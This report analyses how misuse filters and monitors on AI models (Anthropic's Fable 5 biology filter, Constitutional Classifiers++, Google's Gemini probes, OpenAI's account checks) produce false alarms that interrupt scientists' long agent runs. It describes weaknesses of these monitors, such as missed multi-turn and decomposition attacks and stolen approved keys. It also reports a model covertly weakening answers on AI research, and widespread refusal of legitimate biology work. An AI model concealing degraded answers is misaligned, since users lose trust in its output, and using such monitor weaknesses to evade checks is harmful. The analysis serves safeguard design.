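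It should be easier to measure false alarms, since that requires only legitimate projects, but they have to be different enough from one another. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested a screening system for plans to edit human genomes on 288 legitimate plans, and it refused none of them. If a system refuses none of n independent plans, the highest refusal rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is

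1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 288 plans, this gives about 1%. But the researchers produced all 288 from three templates. If we count each template as one plan, n is 3 and the true refusal rate could be as high as 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures. The rate also covers only outright refusals, not legitimate plans that the system might send to a human reviewer.

By the same formula, a monitor would have to review about 300 independent legitimate projects without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it was below 0.1%. Even at a rate of 0.1%, most flags would be wrong if only one research project in 10,000 were dangerous.

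## What do false alarms cost scientists who run long agent jobs?

Very few people who run long research jobs mean any harm, so nearly every alarm is false. A job with hundreds of steps also gives a monitor hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

### How small error rates add up

When harmful conversations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber hits even at a low false positive rate. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, ten of them harmful. With the 65.8% recall and 1.47% false positive rate of the cross-account monitor by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, the service would catch about 7 of the ten and raise about 14,700 false alarms, or roughly 2,200 for every harmful conversation caught.

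Even that estimate is probably too favourable, because the researchers counted recall by attack campaign and false alarms by conversation. The monitor may have missed some conversations in a campaign that counted as caught, so it might find fewer than seven of the ten.

If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, the false ones would take 1,225 hours. This workload is one reason for companies to let software act on alarms immediately, which shifts much of the burden of a false alarm from the reviewer to the user.

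A second illustration shows the effect of length. Suppose that a monitor checks every step, that each harmless step has the same chance p of causing a false alarm, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a run of n steps is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Runs interrupted if p is 0.1% | Runs interrupted if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
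| 200 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

The last row is realistic. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had worked largely autonomously for more than a week on genomics research, assembling data on millions of cells from 138 animal species and training a model to find cells that do the same job in different animals. An agent that took one step every two minutes would take about 5,000 steps in a week. To interrupt only 1% of harmless runs of that length, a monitor could raise at most one false alarm per 500,000 steps or so.

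False alarms tend to cluster, because whatever made a monitor flag one step is usually still there at the next. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, a 500-step run has an average of half a false alarm, with or without clustering. But those alarms would affect 39% of runs if they were independent, and only 5% if they came in bursts of ten.

That is better for most users and much worse for a few. Imagine a filter that flags 10% of the steps in toxicology projects, which make up 1% of all projects, and no steps in any other project. Its average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but a toxicologist has a better than even chance of being interrupted within seven steps and practically no chance of finishing 500. Starting again doesn't help, because the project is still about toxicology.

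Judging the whole run once, at the end, avoids this accumulation but comes too late to prevent any harm. Operators can compromise by checking at intervals. Five checks in a 500-step run, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would interrupt at most about 5% of harmless runs, but an agent could take up to 100 steps between checks.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

The best-documented public case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but it adds classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

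Anthropic said that these fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average was not representative of biologists' sessions, because Anthropic intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic no longer considered that enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and partly because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, without being trained for the task, at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic considered this promising for medicine, but also a sign that similar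 models could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The company estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Using a broad filter let those users start immediately, but it caused more false alarms for users who do ask about biology.

Many users thought the filter went too far. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic then suspended the model for part of June. It returned with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak that had led to US export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

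In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology filter. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates permitted from restricted content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

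That number also gives a rough estimate of how imprecise the first filter was. If people asked the same questions before and after the change, and the new filter still stops everything it should, then at least 85% of the original fallbacks were false alarms by Anthropic's August standard. The real share would be higher, because the company says some of the remaining fallbacks are also mistakes. As a safety margin, it deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the restricted ones.

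Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research. But without recall figures for the old and new versions, outsiders can't tell whether the 85% came entirely from more accurate classification or partly from missing more of this research.

The revision mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and doctors with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic would not count a blocked virologist as a false alarm, since the filter is meant to block virology, but the virologist loses just as much work. Published false positive rates can therefore fall a long way without helping scientists who run long jobs much.

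The later versions keep this restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says that the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, also has strong biology safeguards, and that biomedical organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead. A biologist without that approval should still expect fallbacks.

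### When a job stops

A false alarm that stops an agent at midnight may leave it idle until morning, whereas someone chatting with a model can rephrase a blocked question in a few seconds. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a subscriber describes leaving the coding agent Codex to work overnight on a research task before a deadline in August. Codex stopped with a notice about biological research that could pose security risks. The subscriber asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same notice again.

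This is one person's account, so it shows the damage a stop can do but not how often stops happen. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* also mentions Fable 5 users whose harmless requests set off the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session mid-task, but it gives no count.

The loss depends on whether the agent can pick up where it left off. If it has to start from the beginning after every false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the average number of steps needed to finish a run of n steps is

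((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p.

If p is 0.1%, a 500-step job would take about 650 steps on average, which is tolerable. A 2,000-step job would take about 6,400 steps, more than three times its length. Saving work regularly avoids most of this waste, but only if the agent can get past the point that caused the alarm.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An agent reviewing the literature could therefore set off an alarm by opening a paper its user had never read. If the user switches back to Fable while the blocked request is still in the conversation, the filter may well block it again. These errors are correlated, as in the toxicology example, and an agent on a longer job reads more material that could cause them.

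If a customer has built their own agent, Anthropic's API responds to a false alarm with a refusal unless the customer has set it up to switch models. The refusal comes with the standard success code and a reason for stopping, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat it as a finished answer.

Blocked requests can also cost money. Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to make repeated attacks on the filter more expensive. It says biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives, as of September 2026. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked request carrying 200,000 tokens of earlier work would cost $2, before any discount for text the service had already stored. That is a small loss compared with a lost night, but an agent that kept retrying could run up a noticeable bill.

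### When a weaker model takes over

Falling back to a different model keeps the job going, which is usually better than a refusal. But a researcher may not notice that another model did part of the work.

Within days of Fable 5's release, independent testers had to search Claude Code's logs to find out which model had done what. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A scientist who read only the results of an overnight job could easily have missed a switch and credited an analysis to the wrong model in a paper.

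The most relevant figures come from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks with checkable results. Fable 5's safeguards affected about 35% of the tasks. The filter flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and passed the work to Opus 4.8 partway through. The success rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus took over.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 had done alone and 24.0% of the full set, so it must have done about equally well on the rest. This suggests that the gap isn't just due to the science tasks being harder. If the tasks were also about equally hard for Fable, the switch to Opus eliminated roughly one in every four or five successes. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, though. If Opus took over on 35% of the tasks, the combined success rate should have been about 21%, but the testers reported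 22.0%.

Other tests show that the alarms affected some subjects far more than others, which an overall score can hide. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 once with Opus's replacement answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On its overall index, the score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Vals AI also reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

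All of these tests predate the August revision, and the results for basic biology would probably be better now. They are still the best public evidence on how a fallback affects a long task.

Fable 5 had one safeguard that was silent by design, but it applied to AI research rather than biology. Goldman reported that, according to the model's 319-page system card, Fable would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building frontier AI systems without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. According to a notice quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, these requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal.

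The episode matters to other scientists because a hidden reduction in quality is harder to deal with than a refusal. A researcher who gets a refusal can try another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may conclude that the idea was bad. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would also hinder people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

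### How much time does a weaker model cost?

Nobody has published a direct measurement of how much working time scientists lose to false alarms. Anthropic's comparisons between its models give some idea of what a biologist loses in a fallback. In blind tests, its scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 made parts of their work about ten times faster, but that estimate doesn't show how much an Opus model would have helped.

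In a later exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 for difficult research planning, and graders estimated how long it would have taken to reproduce their reports without it. They estimated 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that scientists would lose nearly seven working days per project by moving from the stronger model to the weaker one.

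That is a rough proxy at best. The graders estimated the time rather than measuring it, and the two sets of reports were not the same work. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so some of the time saved would have gone into plans that might never have worked. The exercise was also part of Anthropic's assessment of biological threats, and the filter exists because the help that would save an honest team a week would do the same for a malicious one.

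### Avoided topics and less guarded models

Some effects of false alarms never appear in a provider's logs. A researcher who expects an interruption may leave out the risky part of a project, choose another subject or stop using the model. SecureBio warns that a policy of declining whenever in doubt could affect clinicians, frustrate students and teachers, and hold back useful research. No one has published a count of the projects that people changed or abandoned because they expected to be interrupted.

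*Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that the damage would be severe if every new model had the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch. In that scenario, people couldn't ask about their own health or their university courses, a model might refuse everything because of a user's past interest in biology, and progress on new treatments would eventually slow. The scenario is hypothetical, and Anthropic relaxed those safeguards within two months. But the worry about past interests has some basis, since Anthropic's checks do read the model's memory.

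Anthropic says that Fable 5 and 5.1 are "not recommended" for professional biology research, so some scientists have presumably switched to other models. Before Fable 5's release, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) noted that some companies' policies were slowing public access to agents that use biological AI tools. But nobody has published how many researchers switched or which models they chose.

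The evidence that people under investigation switch services is firmer. The platform that Anthropic found giving life scientists covert access to Claude later sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. If honest scientists do the same, or turn to downloadable models, the stricter company loses their business and can no longer monitor their research. A very cautious filter could then reduce risky biology on one service while leaving the total unchanged and harder to see.

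Testers have measured how often Fable 5 switched models and how well it did afterwards, but only on benchmarks. There are rough estimates of lost time and personal accounts of stopped jobs. The claims that scientists avoid topics or move to other models are supported mainly by arguments.

### Is a missed catastrophe worse?

Anthropic accepted this many false alarms because it believes misuse of biology could be catastrophic. A false alarm takes up some of a scientist's time, but a missed weapons project could kill many people, so a filter might be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false.

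In the rarity illustration, there are 2,200 false alarms for every hit, so blocking is worthwhile if the average hit prevents more than 2,200 times as much harm as a false alarm costs. If each false alarm wastes $500 of a researcher's time, the average hit has to prevent more than $1.1 million of harm. If only one hit in 10,000 would otherwise have led to an attack, that attack would have to cause more than $11 billion of damage. A deliberately caused pandemic could easily do that, so blocking can be worthwhile even if the filter is imprecise and the chance of disaster is low.

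Blocking a model prevents harm only if that model would give an attacker something that the fallback model, a competitor's model or a textbook would not. Anthropic says Fable 5 could do so. Anthropic's system card for the original release states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. But these groups are also the most able to get help elsewhere, and each capable model with weaker safeguards reduces the harm that one company's filter can prevent.

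Anthropic also adds protections before it has proof that a model is dangerous. It explained an earlier decision to do so by writing that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. That standard is reasonable when the possible harm is enormous and irreversible, but it makes restrictions hard to lift, because harm is more difficult to rule out as models become more capable.

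The argument also depends on the filter stopping dangerous projects. A careful adversary would disguise them, and in the tests on disguised biology tasks, many safeguards refused legitimate work more often than the disguised work. If a filter catches mostly honest virologists, accepting more false alarms does little to prevent a catastrophe.

The $500 figure may also be too low. Most interruptions delay work by an hour or a day, but a few could delay a treatment or vaccine that would have saved lives. A calculation that includes unlikely disasters should also include the small chance of holding up a medical breakthrough. Neither can be estimated well, although a pandemic can't be undone, whereas a delayed treatment usually arrives eventually.

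Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the filter by pointing out that Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without safeguards, so the realistic alternative to falling back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time. That is convincing for most users. But a toxicologist, whose requests mostly go to Opus anyway, gained much less from the release and now also has to check which model finished the job.

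## What can a company do besides blocking the run?

When a run is flagged, a company can examine it more closely, switch to a weaker model, ask the user a question, call in a human reviewer, or let the run finish and review the account afterwards. The best response depends on how strong the evidence is and whether anyone could undo the harm if the company waited.

### From a closer look to a ban

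These responses run roughly from the fastest and mildest to the slowest and most severe.

| Response | When it takes effect | Effect on a legitimate run | Effect on harm that nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check on all traffic | During every exchange | Too small to notice | None by itself, since it only picks out what to examine |
| Stronger check on flagged traffic | Within the same exchange | A short delay | Can prevent it if the agent waits for the result |
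| Fallback to a weaker model | From the next answer | The run continues, perhaps with worse results | Makes it less likely, unless the weaker model is good enough |
| Request for clarification | When the user replies | One question, but an unattended run stops | Delays it, though the user can lie |
| Pause for human review | When a reviewer is free | Hours or days of waiting | Can prevent it if the reviewer recognises the danger |
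| Later review of the account | After the run | None, unless the reviewer makes a mistake | Too late for this run, but perhaps not for the next |
| Suspension | After a decision about the account | Stops all of the user's projects | Ends the help but takes nothing back |

When harm can't be undone, the most important factor is whether the agent has to wait for the check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one safeguard that makes the model wait and another that doesn't. In higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the model's activations as it writes. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a second check runs on the answer. The system then either blocks the rest of the answer or continues after a short delay.

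OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions runs alongside the agent, so steps go ahead without waiting for it. It can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. This suits most of a long research job, where hundreds of steps are harmless. It offers less protection against harm done in a single step, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

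In some products, when the monitor stops a run, the user can read an explanation, look at what the agent did and decide whether to resume. That makes sense if the agent was doing something the user didn't want, since the user is probably the person it would have harmed. It would be useless against a user who had split up a harmful goal on purpose, because that user could press "resume". Customers who use the model through the API can't resume a conversation that the monitor has stopped, so a false alarm could end an overnight job.

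Asking the user to clarify has a similar weakness, because the user can lie, as the operator of the bulk-mail system in Cisco Talos's logs apparently did. But for an honest scientist who is at the keyboard, answering one question is much better than losing access to the model.

### Anthropic's check on every exchange

Checking all traffic is practical for a company only if the first check uses very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute used by its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

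Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Testers found that the input classifier could miss harmful information scattered among harmless passages, and that the output classifier could miss it when an answer made sense only alongside the question. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, in the context of the conversation.

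Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. That is less than half the rate, but two cases are too few to rule out chance. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

The final version puts a linear probe in front of it. The probe applies a simple formula to the activations that the protected model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

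final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so about one in 110 escalations led to a flag. The system used roughly a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone. In 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no single method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

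The 0.05% refusal rate presumably includes some correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate. But if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the average false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Even a false positive rate of 0.05% per query would interrupt about 22% of 500-query runs if the errors were independent. Scientists could be interrupted more often than average, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

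The trial also used a much narrower filter than the one Anthropic later launched with Fable 5, so we can infer little from the 0.05% about that model's fallbacks. The system also reads an answer only in the context of the same conversation.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes the user's input. The findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

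The researchers' main difficulty was with long inputs. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If a harmful request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token input, and its tokens score 10 while all the others score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless input. In the tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs.

The probe the researchers selected takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, that would be 10, however long the input was. But a longer input has more stretches that could score highly by accident. Another design that used the highest scores falsely flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, while the selected probe flagged 1.23%.

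The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a judge:

| Test material | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary coding requests, short | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding requests, very long | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Security conversations that resemble attacks | 11.48% | 19.67% |
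| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long inputs | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The probe flagged harmless security questions nearly ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. This was partly deliberate. When the researchers chose a threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of one on a security question, because they considered occasional mistakes on security questions acceptable. That is sensible for a service with millions of ordinary users, but a security researcher mostly experiences the higher false-alarm rate.

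The probe also missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. It would probably miss a larger share of decomposition attacks, which may never become openly malicious, as those artificial conversations eventually did. Looking for the most suspicious short passage is a poor way to find harm that is spread thinly over a long run, even though the activations at each token reflect earlier text.

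Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the same text. When the researchers used the probe's clearest scores and sent only the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A combination could outperform Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

### OpenAI's checks on conversations and accounts

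OpenAI's filter for biology and cybersecurity has two stages as well. A fast classifier identifies conversations on these topics, and a specially trained reasoning model then decides whether to block a response. In SecureBio's test of one safeguarded configuration, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

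This filter, like Anthropic's and Google's, works within one conversation, but OpenAI's account-level enforcement covers activity across conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. In biology, one warning sign is repeated attempts to get practical help that OpenAI's policy forbids.

OpenAI can then respond in several ways:

- monitor the account more closely
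- apply stricter blocking
- invite the user to apply for verified access
- remove access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help
- suspend or ban the account

Another company's app that sends OpenAI requests for many people can attach an identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

An invitation to apply for verified access is far more useful to a scientist than another refusal. But account-level responses carry over from one project to the next, so a mistaken ban stops all of a person's projects. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" for dual-use work, and it gives no false positive rate for its account decisions.

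Repeated attempts are also ambiguous evidence of bad intent. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that Anthropic removes users who consistently try to get around its safeguards. A virologist who keeps rewording a wrongly blocked question could look much like one of those users, especially if software is used to count attempts.

One argument for slower responses is that weapons projects take a long time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that an inexperienced attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. So besides its immediate filters, Anthropic uses stronger classifiers that examine traffic later, when they have more time and computing power. OpenAI is similarly more worried about repeated, tailored help than about one bad answer.

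Long agent runs weaken that assumption, because an agent can work through hundreds of steps overnight. A review a week later might be early enough to interrupt someone who asks a few questions a day, but an agent would have finished long before then. Even in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help, and that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little guidance.

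### Verified access for scientists

Verified access helps when legitimate work looks dangerous, a problem that better filters can't fully solve. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Even a very good filter might flag a request for help with that work, but checking the laboratory gives the company evidence that isn't in the conversation.

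The Bayes calculation shows how much this could help:

odds of harm after approval = odds beforehand × (share of harmful applicants approved ÷ share of honest applicants approved)

Vetting users helps much more if the check is good at keeping out harmful applicants. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 is harmful, and that a company approves 80% of honest applicants and 2% of harmful ones. About one in 400,000 approved users would then be harmful. If stolen accounts and false documents let 20% of harmful applicants in, the figure would be about one in 40,000. These numbers are invented, and no company has published real ones.

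Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, members can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development while its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it wanted to add domestic and international partners quickly. By November, biomedical organisations could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

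OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and planned work. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still monitors for abuse and blocks help with weapons and other acute risks. The September system card describes Trusted Access for Biology Research, a programme for vetted organisations that has similar conditions.

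OpenAI's cybersecurity programme provides the clearest figures on how much more help approved users can get. In tasks that involved writing a small program to prove that a vulnerability was real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with standard safeguards and 92% with approved access. Even with approved access, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cybersecurity work, which suggests that OpenAI can relax its limits on one kind of help without removing all of them.

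### Who gets left out, and who gets in

A small laboratory may do careful work without having a service agreement, a security department or an account manager at OpenAI. OpenAI lets individuals apply for its cybersecurity programme, but its biology programmes are for organisations. Nationality can matter too. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations, a public health laboratory outside the US could not have used it to study a local outbreak, however good its safety record.

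Even a verified scientist may still not have access to the model best suited to their work. When Anthropic announced free and discounted subscriptions for 10,000 scientists, it said that it would verify the head of each research group but still limit biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models.

People can also disguise their location or identity. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported country who reached Claude through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. This is good evidence that network location is a weak check. It is weaker evidence against programmes that examine an institution, because an institution is harder to invent than an account.

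Someone could steal an approved user's password or API key, the code a program uses to identify itself. Such a key would be unusually valuable because it comes with looser safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 report says the company pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, particularly those of organisations with exemptions. OpenAI requires individual members of its main cybersecurity access tier to turn on stronger account security.

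Insiders are harder to stop because their passwords are real and their employer has passed the check. An employee could use approved access for a private project, or the whole institution could have a harmful purpose it didn't disclose. Both companies still monitor approved users, but the monitor has to allow them more dual-use work, so an insider's requests would stand out less.

Verification is still probably the best available option for a virologist or toxicologist who would otherwise face constant fallbacks. It works best as an additional source of evidence, with monitoring after approval. Basing approval mainly on a laboratory's size or country is unfair, since neither shows whether its research is dangerous.

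### Keeping enough records

Reviewing an account requires a history of its activity, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep one, even for the 30 days that Anthropic's retention rule required. In September 2026, Anthropic attempted a compromise by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers hold the stored data.

The system automatically checks a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen passwords or keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who keep the records in their own cloud accounts pay their cloud provider for storage.

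Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. The system had reached public beta by late November, so for almost three months Anthropic accepted a risk it had earlier considered serious enough to justify the 30-day rule. It made this concession to customers who might otherwise have left.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customers who helped design the system were a self-selected group of large buyers. It has customers review their own alerts. A bank has people who do that all day, but a small laboratory may have nobody with the time or training and might reasonably prefer that Anthropic did it.

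Retention also affects what a monitor can do during a single run. Some requests to OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The company's misalignment monitor can still check these requests and send alerts, but it can't connect them into one run or pause that run automatically. Because of OpenAI's privacy commitments, some users also won't get a detailed explanation of why the monitor stopped their conversation. A customer who asks OpenAI to keep no records may therefore find a false alarm harder to understand.

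### Delaying the model itself

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is meant to allow more testing and stronger security so that bad actors can't easily misuse the models, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026).

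Anthropic is separately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

The release pause reverses Anthropic's decision in June to release Fable 5 with a broad biology filter instead of waiting for a more precise one. The burden of that decision fell mostly on biologists, whereas a pause makes everyone who wants the next model wait. Biologists lose less than most from a pause because the filters would probably have kept them from using much of the next model anyway.

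Whether virologists eventually benefit depends on how the filters improve. A filter that catches more attacks by blocking more virology would make the next model safer but no more useful to them. A more precise filter, or access for more verified users, could make it both safer and more useful.

The pause can't prevent misuse of models that are already available, including those from other companies. Amodei has therefore also called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. He also wants rules that would block a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.
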